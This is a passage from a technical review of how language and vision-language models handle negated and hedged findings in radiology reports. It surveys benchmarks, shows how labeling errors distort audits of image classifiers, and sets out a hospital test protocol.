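|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 62.4% | 45.7% | 9.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (Google) | 51.0% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MedGemma 4B (Google) | 30.0% | 56.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (Alibaba) | 30.0% | 46.2% | 64.8% |

GPT-4o ranked first when the questions included a negated option and last on the positive-only control. Someone who ran only the control would have picked one of the two MedGemma models, which chose the negated option on 45% and 66% of the questions that offered it.

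Surprisingly, GPT-4o did worse on the control. Fang and colleagues suggest that it may use the negated option to rule out other answers. The design makes this possible because the correct answer is always the finding that also appears with "no" in front of it. A program that always chose that finding would score 100% without looking at the X-ray. The researchers' repair rule, which replaces a chosen "No consolidation" with "Consolidation" and never uses the image, raised MedGemma 4B from 31.5% to 96.6% on the full set of 235 questions. The main test therefore measures how a model responds to the wording of the options more than how well it reads X-rays.

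The control is also not perfectly matched to the main test. The third option in the main test seems to have been a second finding that the X-ray did show, while both wrong options in the control were findings absent from the X-ray. Some of the difference between the two columns may come from that change.

Fang and colleagues repeated the main test on 135,754 questions from the CheXpert training set. MedGemma 4B picked the denial on 62.6% of questions and the third option on only about 4%, so it was not guessing, although its score of 33.05% was about what guessing among three options would give. The labels in that training set come from the rule-based CheXpert labeler and contain mistakes, but random mistakes would not explain why the model chose the denial so consistently.

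The wording of the denial made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models chose it on the 235 questions.

| Wording of the denial | MedGemma 4B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "No X" | 153 | 153 |
| "Absence of X" | 178 | 140 |
| "X is not present" | 124 | 188 |
| "No evidence of X" | 215 | 168 |
| "Clear of X" | 214 | 132 |

The two models tied on "No X". "X is not present" was the least attractive wording for MedGemma and the most attractive for Qwen. A test with only one template would have missed both differences.

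The researchers also asked the model to name a finding that was absent. If edema was absent, the correct answer was "Edema", and "No edema" counted as an error. GPT-4o scored 2.2% on 507 of these questions. This low score is weak evidence of misreading, because "No edema" would still give a doctor the right fact about the patient.

A model can easily learn the format of a test. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma 4B and Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 questions in the same format, using different patients, and both models then scored 100% on the main test and on the test of absent findings. The researchers point out that a model could pass by following a simple policy, such as avoiding options that start with "No" when it has to name a finding that is present, and they do not claim that the models had learned to understand denials.

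### Keeping the meaning and changing the wording

Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, instead kept the clinical meaning fixed. Their benchmark, MedNeg-Bench, has 6,965 pairs of multiple-choice questions about Boston chest X-rays. One question in each pair describes absent findings with negation, as in "no pneumonia". The other replaces each denial with an affirmative phrase, such as "normal heart size" for "no cardiomegaly" or "sharp costophrenic angles" for "no pleural effusion". Two radiologists helped choose the phrases, and the language model GPT-5.1 wrote the questions.

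A model that understands both affirmative and negated phrasings should score the same on both. The researchers tested models that convert an image and a caption into sets of numbers and measure how well the two match. All of them did better on the affirmative version. For CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose model, the gap was 15.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning CLIP on about a million image and caption pairs, many with negation, reduced the gap to 2.8 points.

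Some of the replacement phrases are doubtful. "Aerated alveoli" replaces "no pneumonia", but radiologists rarely write it, and air in the alveoli (the small air sacs of the lung) doesn't rule out pneumonia elsewhere. A medically trained reviewer checked 100 questions and found 95 fully consistent, so outright mistakes are probably too rare to explain a 15-point gap.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In the X-ray control task, the model chose between "shows Lung Opacity" and "shows Atelectasis". In the negation task, it chose between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH, both medical models, when the task involved negation.

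Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP-type models represent "a dog" and "no dog" with almost the same numbers. The models learn strong links between words and the things in pictures, but words like "no" have little effect. On one set of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right option was affirmative and 3% when it was negated. Larger and newer models of this type did no better.

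### What applies to software that reads reports

CXR-ContraBench, MedNeg-Bench and NegBench test models that interpret images, so their error rates don't apply to report classifiers. In these tests, the model has to compare a denial in one of the possible answers with an image. A report classifier processes a denial in the report's text, which seems to be much easier for language models. In the audit of 565 labels, Doubao rarely recorded a denied finding as present.

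The closest parallel is a prompt that asks a language model to choose between statements such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", instead of labels such as "present" and "negated". The model might also be biased towards one wording, though none of the three benchmarks tested this. A hospital could check by running the same reports with each set of answers.

The size and direction of a wording gap probably also differ. A labeler with a list of phrases would likely do better on "no pneumonia" than on "aerated alveoli", because the second phrase doesn't contain the name of the finding. Abbasi and colleagues found the reverse.

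The test designs are more useful than the scores. With any classifier that reads text, testers can run a positive-only control beside the full test, use several wordings for each status, and compare results on matched versions of one report. None of the three benchmarks covers hedged findings, so testers would have to write the hedged versions themselves.

### Six statuses for clinical notes

Benchmarks for clinical notes often use more statuses than chest X-ray benchmarks do. The best-known scheme comes from a 2010 competition run by i2b2, a US research programme. In the competition's test set, each of the 12,592 mentions of medical problems has one of six statuses.

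Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) used it to compare several systems in *Beyond Negation Detection*. They work for John Snow Labs, which sells some of the systems they tested. The table shows results for GPT-4o and for the company's best overall system, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that they fine-tuned on the competition's training notes.

| Status | Example from the notes | Test mentions | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Llama |
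|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| Absent | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Possible | "likely embolic", of a stroke | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | Pain, in an instruction to take tablets if needed | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 |
| Conditional | "short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 148 | none | none |
| Someone else's | A heart attack that the patient's mother had | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |
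| Weighted average | | | 0.901 | 0.962 |

The overall gap of six points probably overstates the difference between the two approaches. Llama was trained on labelled notes from the same collection, while GPT-4o had only a prompt with one example. GPT-4o also ran on altered notes, because the licence forbids sending the originals to a cloud service. Software had replaced personal details and medical terms, and some of the replacements may have produced sentences that no doctor would write.

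NegEx scored 0.897 on absent findings, slightly higher than GPT-4o. But the researchers scored NegEx on only 1,978 of the 2,594 denied findings, because it had not matched the other 616 to a mention in the notes.

The pattern of scores across statuses is more reliable than the ranking of products. No system in the comparison, including those trained on these notes, scored above 0.79 on "possible". The company's separate radiology model, which uses three statuses, shows a smaller drop, with published scores of 0.95 for confirmed findings, 0.96 for negative ones and 0.86 for suspected ones.

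Some of the i2b2 statuses are less useful for radiology reports than others, since radiologists seldom write about relatives' illnesses or symptoms that occur only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on climbing stairs. The scheme also lacks a "historical" status for past illness.

### A benchmark with faulty answers

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) consists of 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients in Boston, in categories such as negation, uncertainty and family history. In the system under test, a rule-based classifier with 122 trigger patterns assigns a status to each fact in a record, and a language model answers questions from the labelled facts. There are seven statuses, with past illness separate from family history. Stinard also built the system and founded a start-up that is exploring uses for the technology.

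Adding the status labels did not improve accuracy overall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0% without them and 46.2% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy rose by 22.7 points on negation questions and 15.0 points on uncertainty questions, but fell by 30 points on questions about past conditions and 45 points on questions about the order of events. These category figures are rough because each category had only 20 to 30 questions. Accuracy rose to 60.2% when the system also chose which facts to retrieve based on the type of question.

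The reference answers were a larger problem. Software had generated them, and a physician had corrected 54. Stinard audited a sample of 120 questions and found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. Two outside doctors put the share at 61% to 64% in their own sample. Stinard blames a systematic error in the software, which took "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) to mean that the condition had resolved, although doctors usually mean that it is chronic. A model that read the phrase the way doctors usually do could therefore lose points.

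The automatic scorer also introduced errors. It looked for keywords in each answer, and for several categories, including uncertainty, it did not check whether the answer asserted or denied them. It agreed with the physician on only 54.2% of answers, with a kappa of 0.18.

Matched statements avoid most of this trouble, because the person who writes "There is no left pleural effusion" knows the right label without running any software. Even so, Huang and colleagues, who wrote their own items, had to correct three of the 131 labels.

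### How much invented sentences can show

A classifier's score on these constructed statements is a poor guide to how often it makes errors in a hospital. MedGemma 4B chose a denial on 62.6% of the questions that Fang and colleagues built to expose this error. On 30,000 questions from ReXVQA, a general chest X-ray benchmark, it made only 51 contradictions (0.17%) of the kind their repair rule corrects. Huang and colleagues also warn that their constructed sets do not estimate error rates on naturally occurring text.

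A model's overall benchmark score can hide poor performance on negation. On a sample of 5,000 ReXVQA questions, MedGemma 4B answered 82.4% correctly overall but 43.1% of those with explicit negation, which were too few to lower the overall score much.

A tester can partly correct for how often each wording occurs by weighting the error rates by frequency in real reports. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of constructed denials with "no" or "no evidence of", and 40% of those with each of seven rarer wordings. The plain average over the nine wordings is 31%. In the chest X-ray reports that the NegEx group studied, "no" and "no evidence" made up about 90% of negations, so the expected error rate there would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. A hospital can find its own weights by counting phrases in its reports, without labelling them. The calculation assumes that the classifier handles real sentences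 as well as invented ones with the same phrase, which is doubtful because real sentences can contain long lists and typing errors. Measuring the actual rate requires labelled real reports, as in the Taiwan studies.

Unnatural sentences are easier to fix. Testers can take a sentence from a real report, change only the status of the finding, and ask a radiologist whether a colleague might have written the result. That would remove "aerated alveoli" and Jev's double negative while keeping "cannot exclude" and "resolved".

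Constructed tests are most useful for wordings that are rare in ordinary samples. The 687 Boston reports contain only eight hedged mentions of pneumothorax. A tester can write a hundred in an afternoon, each with a matched denial and a matched assertion. If the classifier labels most of the hedges "negated", the hospital knows it can't rely on the classifier for those phrases, even without knowing how often they occur. A perfect score is weaker evidence, because it covers only the wordings the tester thought of.

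## How labelling errors distort the evaluation of image classifiers

The mistakes that constructed tests expose matter most when a labeler's output is used to judge other software. Hospitals increasingly use labelers to judge image classifiers, the AI systems that look for findings on scans. An image classifier can lose accuracy after a hospital replaces a scanner or starts seeing different patients, so the hospital has to keep checking it. That requires a correct answer for every scan, which radiologists have little time to supply. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, write that radiologists often resist verifying AI results as they work.

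Comparing the classifier's output with labels taken from the reports avoids that work. The American College of Radiology does this for many sites through its Assess-AI registry, which uses language models to extract the labels. An announcement reposted by The ICE Community in 2026 lists twelve uses, including pneumothorax, pulmonary embolism and free air in the abdomen. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) consider it unrealistic for experts to settle every case once an AI is in use, but they warn against treating report-reading tools as infallible.

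### Why a perfect classifier can seem to miss half the cases

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, used a simulation to study how far labelling errors can distort the evaluation of image classifiers. They simulated 10,000 cases, with the prevalence of the disease set at 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and a labeler whose sensitivity (recall) and specificity were each between 90% and 100%. They then scored simulated image classifiers against its labels. Because they had set each classifier's true accuracy, they could compare it with the accuracy measured against those labels.

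Labelling errors can make even a perfect image classifier appear to miss disease. Among 10,000 patients at 10% prevalence, 1,000 have the disease and 9,000 don't. Suppose the labeler correctly labels all 1,000 but has a specificity of 90%, so it also labels 900 patients without the disease as diseased. A perfect image classifier flags only the 1,000 real cases. The 900 mislabelled patients count as misses, so the classifier's observed sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900, or 53%.

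Observed sensitivity is the share of the labeler's positive cases that the image classifier also flags. A perfect classifier flags the correct ones and no others, so its observed sensitivity equals the labeler's precision. If *p* is the prevalence, and *Se* and *Sp* are the labeler's sensitivity and specificity, then

observed sensitivity = (*p* × *Se*) / (*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*))

The preprint's abstract reports an observed sensitivity of 53% for a labeler with 95% specificity, while its results section reports the same figure for 90% specificity. The results section matches the formula. At 95% specificity, the labeler wrongly labels 450 patients as positive, and the observed sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,450, or 69%.

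The table applies the formula to a labeler that finds every true case. The simulation did not cover prevalences below 10%, but many urgent findings are rarer than that.

| Labeler's specificity | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 95% | 17% | 51% | 69% | 90% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% | 53% | 81% |

System B in the worked example had a precision of 61.5% when the test left out hedged reports. A perfect image classifier evaluated against System B's labels would therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 61.5%. A hospital that had tested System B only on positive reports would know its recall, 96%, but not its precision, so it would have no reason to expect this result. The hospital might well conclude that the image classifier was missing more than a third of pneumothoraces, and stop using it.

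### Why specificity matters more for rare findings

A labeler that misses cases does much less damage at low prevalence. Suppose it has perfect specificity but finds only 900 of the 1,000 patients who have the condition. A perfect image classifier flags all 900, so its observed sensitivity is 100%. Its other 100 flags count as false alarms, but because more than 9,000 patients are labelled healthy, its observed specificity falls only to 98.9%.

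Chavoshi and colleagues found the same imbalance with an image classifier whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 95%. Raising the labeler's sensitivity from 90% to 100% narrowed the range of possible observed sensitivities by at most 6 percentage points, while raising its specificity by the same amount narrowed it by up to 24. A positive-only evaluation therefore measures a labeler's sensitivity but not its specificity, which matters more for checking an image classifier on a rare finding.

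At high prevalence the effect reverses. If 9,000 of the 10,000 patients have the disease and the labeler misses 10% of them, it labels 900 sick patients as healthy, along with the 1,000 healthy ones. A perfect image classifier then has an observed specificity of 1,000 / 1,900, again 53%. Few findings are that common, although tubes and lines on intensive care X-rays might be.

The same image classifier can also appear to perform differently at two hospitals because the finding is more common at one of them. With a labeler of 95% specificity, a perfect classifier would have an observed sensitivity of 69% where 10% of patients have the finding and 90% where 30% do. This could affect registries such as Assess-AI, which compares each site with national benchmarks and similar facilities, according to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*. Comparing similar facilities should remove some of the effect if they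 see the finding about equally often.

Chest X-ray labels tend to have the most errors in the oldest patients, as *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes. An image classifier could therefore appear to work worse in older people even if it worked equally well at every age.

Errors in test labels also matter outside simulations. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compared recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes with a more reliable source and found that 771 of 4,159 were wrong. Correcting the training labels hardly changed the prediction model, but correcting the test labels changed its measured performance. Adding false positives to the test labels sharply lowered the AUROC but raised average precision, another common summary score, so the direction of the distortion can depend on the measure.

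### Two audits of software that detects bleeding

Flanders and colleagues tested a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals, and it flagged 1,469 of them. They then built four sets of labels from the same radiology reports, using different combinations of nine language models, and scored the detector against each set. The last column is a rough calculation from the published scores.

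| Source of the labels | Detector's sensitivity | Detector's precision | Scans labelled as bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.51 | 0.59 | about 1,700 |
| Three best models | 0.53 | 0.62 | about 1,700 |
| All nine models, at least five agreeing | 0.50 | 0.71 | about 2,100 |
| Eight open models, at least four agreeing | 0.46 | 0.74 | about 2,400 |

The detector's output was identical in all four rows, yet its precision varied by 15 points. Accuracy stayed at 94% or 95%.

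The set with the most positive labels gave the lowest sensitivity, as the simulation would predict if many of the extra labels were wrong. In a sample of 1,490 reports reviewed by two radiologists, the eight-model vote had a specificity of 0.37, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o. Both figures greatly understate specificity on ordinary reports, because the sample consisted mainly of cases where the vote and the detector disagreed. Some of the errors were unrelated to negation. The prompt asked about "intracranial" bleeding without explaining the term, and the models often counted scalp swelling or bruising.

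*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) audited a detector of the same kind at Emory University. GPT-4o labelled 3,136 of 48,208 head CTs as showing a bleed. The detector flagged 81.5% of those 3,136, well below the 93.6% sensitivity on which the US regulator had cleared it.

GPT-4o's sensitivity in the test was 0.96 and its specificity 0.97. If those figures held across the whole collection, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, only about 56% of its positive labels would be correct. Even a perfect detector would have scored about 56%, so the detector's 81.5% should have been impossible. Either GPT-4o did better on the full collection than in the test, or it and the detector tended to make mistakes on the same scans.

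The first explanation probably accounts for more of the shortfall. The researchers tested the final prompt on only 100 reports, and the 0.97 covers types of bleed as well as the presence of one. If GPT-4o wrongly found a bleed in about 0.9% of the reports without one, a detector with a true sensitivity of 93.6% would score 81.5%, which would explain the entire shortfall. The detector probably did miss some bleeds, though. It found 95.9% of those larger than 10 mm but 75.2% of small ones, as one would expect from real misses.

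Newer labellers should reduce labelling errors but not eliminate them. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compared labels for 18 findings on 100 chest CT reports with a radiologist's. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were slightly better overall than those published with the dataset, and a majority vote of several models was better still. The paper still recommends that people verify the labels in smaller validation sets. A vote can't correct an error that most of the models make.

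### When the report leaves the finding out

A labeler can also read a report correctly and still give a label that doesn't match the image. Li, Dere and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, used software to measure heart width on 246,904 chest X-rays. They counted a heart as enlarged if it took up more than 55% of the width of the chest. About 17% of the X-rays met this threshold.

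The CheXpert labeler recorded an enlarged heart in only about a quarter of those cases, and Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B in about 43%. Software that measured heart width perfectly would appear to have a precision of about 24% or 43%, depending on the labeler. Some of the gap must come from the labelers, since they differ so much. But radiologists may also leave a slightly wide heart out of the report, or judge it normal for that patient, and a better labeler could not recover a finding that isn't in the text.

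### Independent errors and shared errors

Chavoshi and colleagues simulated the labeler's and the image classifier's mistakes as independent. In 5,000 random trials for each setting, the observed sensitivity was usually too low. They acknowledge that real errors may not be independent, and their best and worst cases show how much the results depend on this assumption.

Suppose an image classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% is tested on 10,000 cases, 10% of which are truly positive. If the labeler has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it marks 1,350 cases as positive, 450 of them wrongly.

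| How the errors fall | Labelled positives that the classifier flags | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as little as possible | 850 of 1,350 | 63% |
| They are independent | about 878 of 1,350 | 65% |
| They coincide as much as possible | 1,350 of 1,350 | 100% |

The simulation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the labelling errors, which gives a result close to the worst case. Its downward bias depends on this assumption, and shared errors could raise the score above the true 95%. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) makes the general point that the bias can go in either direction when a test and an imperfect reference share errors.

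For plain denials, it seems reasonable to assume that labelling errors don't depend on how the scan looks. Whether a labeler misreads "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" depends on the radiologist's wording, and two radiologists might describe the same normal X-ray differently. Most of these errors should fall on scans that the image classifier handles correctly, which would make it look worse than it is. Wordings such as "resolved" and "no change" are probably exceptions, because radiologists use them for patients who have been ill, and those patients' scans may still look unusual.

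Hedged findings are more likely to lead the labeler and the image classifier to make the same errors, because radiologists tend to hedge when an image is hard to interpret, and the classifier may struggle with the same image. This is an inference, not a measured result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, which is obvious on 80 X-rays and faint on 20. The radiologists hedge about the 20 faint ones, and the labeler records all 20 as absent.

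- A weak image classifier finds the 80 obvious cases and misses the 20 faint ones. Its true sensitivity is 80%, but its observed sensitivity is 100%, because the labeler has removed every case that it missed.
- A better classifier finds all 100. Its observed sensitivity is also 100%, but the test counts the 20 faint cases as false alarms, so its observed precision is 80%.

The test would rank the weak classifier first. Recording every hedged finding as present would instead favour a classifier that flags faint shadows, whether or not they are a pneumothorax. Excluding the uncertain cases, as the Emory team did, avoids both errors, but the score then covers only the clearer scans.

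AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* describes another audit of bleeding detection, which gives some evidence on shared errors. Radiologists reviewed 200 scans that a detector had flagged and found no bleed in 79 of them. ChatGPT-4 Turbo labelled all 79 reports correctly, so it did not repeat any of the detector's false alarms, but with so few reports the true rate of repeated false alarms could still be nearly 4%. According to Flanders and colleagues, none of the 200 reports was ambiguous, so the audit did not test how ChatGPT-4 Turbo labels hedged findings. The review also excluded scans that the detector had not flagged, where the detector and ChatGPT-4 Turbo might have missed the same bleeds.

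*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) gives indirect evidence that AI can look more helpful than it is when it shares errors with the labels used to test it. Participants labelled medical images before and after seeing an AI's answer. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points against the dataset's original labels, but by only 1.5 points against an independent radiologist standard on the 27 images with an unambiguous answer. The AI may have made some of the same mistakes as the original labels, so people who followed it appeared to improve. The change in the set of images could also explain part of the drop.

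Shared errors can also arise before the labeler reads the report. In the 14 hospitals that Flanders and colleagues studied, radiologists could see the detector's result while dictating. If a radiologist accepted a false alarm, the report would contain the mistake, and a labeler that read the report correctly would produce a label that agreed with the detector.

Hospitals can easily overlook errors that the labeler and the image classifier share. Awais and Rehman suggest sampling cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree, and Assess-AI lets sites investigate disagreements locally. This is an efficient way to find negated findings that the labeler misread, because they usually appear as disagreements. But when the labeler and the classifier make the same mistake, they agree, and the case never reaches the reviewer. Such errors can be found only by also reviewing cases where the two agree,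 and Flanders and colleagues reviewed a small sample of these.

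## A test protocol for negated and hedged findings

Before a hospital relies on a report classifier, for alerts or for checking an image AI, it needs to know how often the classifier labels a negated finding as present and how it labels uncertain findings. The eight steps of this protocol measure both. Researchers have already tried most of the steps separately.

### Step 1: write the rules before testing

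The testers first list the statuses that the classifier may assign, which include at least present, negated, hedged and unmentioned. They add "historical" if the reports often mention past illness. They then write down a label for each wording that people might dispute, such as "no definite effusion", "likely", "unchanged", "resolved" and "no acute osseous abnormality". Most of these have no single right label, so the choice depends on how the hospital plans to use the labels.

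Testers should choose the rule for scoring hedged reports before they see any scores, because otherwise they could pick the one that makes the classifier look best. In the worked example, System B's F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.83 on the same output, depending on the rule.

*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a study of AI on prostate MRI, is a good model. For patients with no biopsy result or recorded score, the researchers will use keyword rules to find reports that rule out significant cancer, and will not apply that label if the report expresses any doubt. They will freeze the rules under a version number before applying them. For each later change, they will record the date, the reason and the number of labels altered, so that readers can judge whether the change mattered.

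The prostate study will drop patients whose reports match an exclusion pattern, which gives it clean negatives. That step doesn't suit a classifier test, which needs to keep its hedged cases.

### Step 2: collect each status separately, and keep one ordinary sample

Reading reports at random produces too few hedged cases. In the Boston training set, pneumothorax was labeled as hedged in 868 of about 223,000 reports, so finding 100 such cases would take roughly 26,000 reports. Testers can work much faster by searching for the finding's name and sorting the matches by status until each group is full. Negated cases accumulate quickly; Weng and colleagues found that 39% of alert words were in negated or irrelevant statements. Testers can also search for hedging phrases such as "cannot exclude", but this finds only the wordings they already know.

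A search by name also misses reports that describe a finding in other words. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* (2026) includes a check for this that takes little work. The researchers used keywords to select CT reports that might describe recurrence or metastasis, then read 300 randomly chosen reports from those the search had rejected. None described a definite recurrence or metastasis, although two or three contained ambiguous phrases such as "viable lesion".

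The separate groups give an error rate for each status but not how often each status occurs. Precision calculated from them would depend on how many cases of each kind the testers chose to collect, so the testers also need an ordinary sample, not filtered by keyword. Su and colleagues used 1,000 consecutive reports. *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data* (Kikuchi, 2026) used 40 random CT reports from a single day at each of seven Japanese institutions. A one-day sample is easy to collect but may reflect who was on duty.

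### Step 3: decide how many cases are enough

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 300 negated findings. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit than a one-sided interval, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. For no errors in 300 cases, it runs from 0% to 1.2%. The cancer researchers published this interval for their 300 rejected reports, but it covers only definite misses. If three ambiguous reports also counted as misses, the interval would be 0.2% to 2.9%.

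The table applies the same exact method to results from earlier studies and to two possible results for hedged findings.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 300 denials | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 2 errors in 289 sentences with negative wording (Doubao) | 0.7% | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| 3 errors in 171 absent findings (Doubao) | 1.8% | 0.4% to 5.0% |
| 9 of 9 cases found | 100% | 66% to 100% |
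| 8 of 9 cases found | 89% | 52% to 99.7% |
| 30 of 50 hedges found | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 60 of 100 hedges found | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The two Doubao rows come from the audit by Li and colleagues, and the row for absent findings is the fairer measure of how Doubao handles denials. Even at the upper limit of 5%, Doubao would do far better than a word search, but that limit is seven times the published 0.7%.

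The Taiwan test set has nine cases of irrelevant speculation. A model that found all nine could still miss a third of such cases in practice. The researchers ran the model three times on the same nine, which shows how much its answers vary but adds no new cases.

All these intervals assume the cases are independent. Fifty reports by one radiologist share that person's habits of wording, so an interval computed from them is too narrow. Testers can reduce the problem by taking one mention per report and spreading the reports across many radiologists.

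An error rate of 1% can still be too high for a rare finding. Among 10,000 reports with a prevalence of 1%, 100 assert the finding and 9,900 don't. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900, it produces 99 false labels, or about one for every report that asserts the finding. It produces fewer when fewer reports mention the finding. If only 2,000 of the 9,900 deny it and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those and no others, it produces 20 false labels.

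In the harder case, where every report without the finding denies it, keeping false labels to one in ten flagged reports would require an error rate of about 0.11%. Showing that rate takes about 2,700 denials classified without an error, which few hospitals will want to label. A quicker way to measure precision is to run the classifier on a large unread batch and read only the reports it flags. At the invented hospital, System B flagged 98 of 1,000 reports, and reading those 98 would show that 50 were flagged wrongly. This method doesn't find missed cases, so it can't replace the labelled groups.

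### Step 4: deal with the shortage of hedged examples

Hedged findings are scarce even in datasets built to study them. RadGraph is a public set of chest X-ray reports in which annotators marked each observation as definitely present ("effusion"), definitely absent ("no consolidation") or uncertain ("possible edema"). It has no "unmentioned" status because the annotators marked words in the text instead of filling in a list of findings. Shetty and colleagues split its training reports into about 2,425 sentences, of which 1,856 contained a present observation, 552 an absent one and 309 an uncertain one. Only 52 of the 511 test sentences contained an uncertain observation.

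Shetty and colleagues tested whether machine-written sentences could make up for missing training examples. They started with only 50 real examples of uncertain observations. A language model wrote and labeled new sentences, using similar ones from those 50 as a guide, and a second model checked the labels. The researchers then trained a small model on different mixtures of these examples, five times each.

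| Machine-written examples added to 50 real ones | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

F1 rose by about ten points, well outside the variation of two to four points between training runs, and then levelled off. But this part of the study seems to have used only the 41 test sentences that contained an uncertain observation, so the scores don't include false alarms in other sentences. Those false alarms were common when the researchers tested a model on all 511 sentences.

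Machine-written examples also helped only where real ones were scarce. Adding them to the full training set raised F1 slightly for uncertain observations, from 0.756 to 0.778, but lowered it for absent ones, from 0.954 to 0.920. The researchers suspect that the language model left some observations in its own sentences unlabelled.

A hospital can reasonably use machine-written reports to train a small model or try out a prompt, but they are a poor substitute for real reports in the final test. Kikuchi's team trained models entirely on Japanese reports written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best one, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, was 95.0% accurate on other machine-written reports and 81.3% accurate on real ones.

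Matched pairs can fill gaps in the test if testers report them separately from the real cases. Testers should also publish the answer key. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a chest X-ray dataset from 2026, illustrates why. Its labels come from a rule that marks a finding as absent if a negative word appears in the 50 characters before it, and as present otherwise. The researchers tried the rule on 100 difficult sentences and counted 94 as correct (confidence interval 87% to 98%). In the other six, long clauses put the negative word more than 50 characters before the finding.

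One of their example sentences is "No focal consolidation; however, pneumonia cannot be completely excluded". "No" stands 33 characters before "pneumonia", so the rule as published would mark pneumonia as absent. The answer key determines whether that was one of the 94 correct answers, but if the key has only two labels, neither fits the sentence well.

### Step 5: have two people label each case

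With one annotator, testers can't tell whether a classifier misread a report or read it as another doctor would. Two people should label each case without seeing the classifier's answer or each other's labels, and a third can settle disagreements. The testers should keep both original labels and publish the agreement for each status.

Leaving out uncertain cases makes agreement look better than it is, as it did in the audit of Doubao. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) reports the agreement between two radiologists on 728 items, but the figures exclude report findings that the radiologists marked "uncertain".

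Testers can also use disagreements between experts when scoring a system. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, recommend grouping cases by how many experts chose the majority label, then scoring each group separately. If three of five experts say a finding is present, the agreement is 0.6. Another expert with the same habits would match the majority label about 60% of the time, so even a very good doctor gets an accuracy of about 0.6 on such cases, while someone guessing between present and absent gets 0.5. A test with many contested cases will therefore make strong and weak systems look alike.

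The demonstration used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert test set. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others served as the human comparison. The table shows the F1 score for Google's Gemini 3 and the average F1 score for the three comparison radiologists.

| Finding and agreement among the five | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, all cases | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
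| Support devices, 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Support devices, 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Cardiomegaly, all cases | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cardiomegaly, 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Cardiomegaly, 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Gemini 3 appears to match the radiologists on cardiomegaly as a whole. On the 162 X-rays where all five radiologists agreed, its F1 was half theirs, but that comparison is weaker than it looks because only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The result for support devices is much firmer because nearly half of the 345 X-rays showed one.

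Elangovan and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring whenever the overall score is below about 80%, as nearly all published scores on hedged findings are. They also recommend reporting the number of experts, the size of each group and its share of positive cases.

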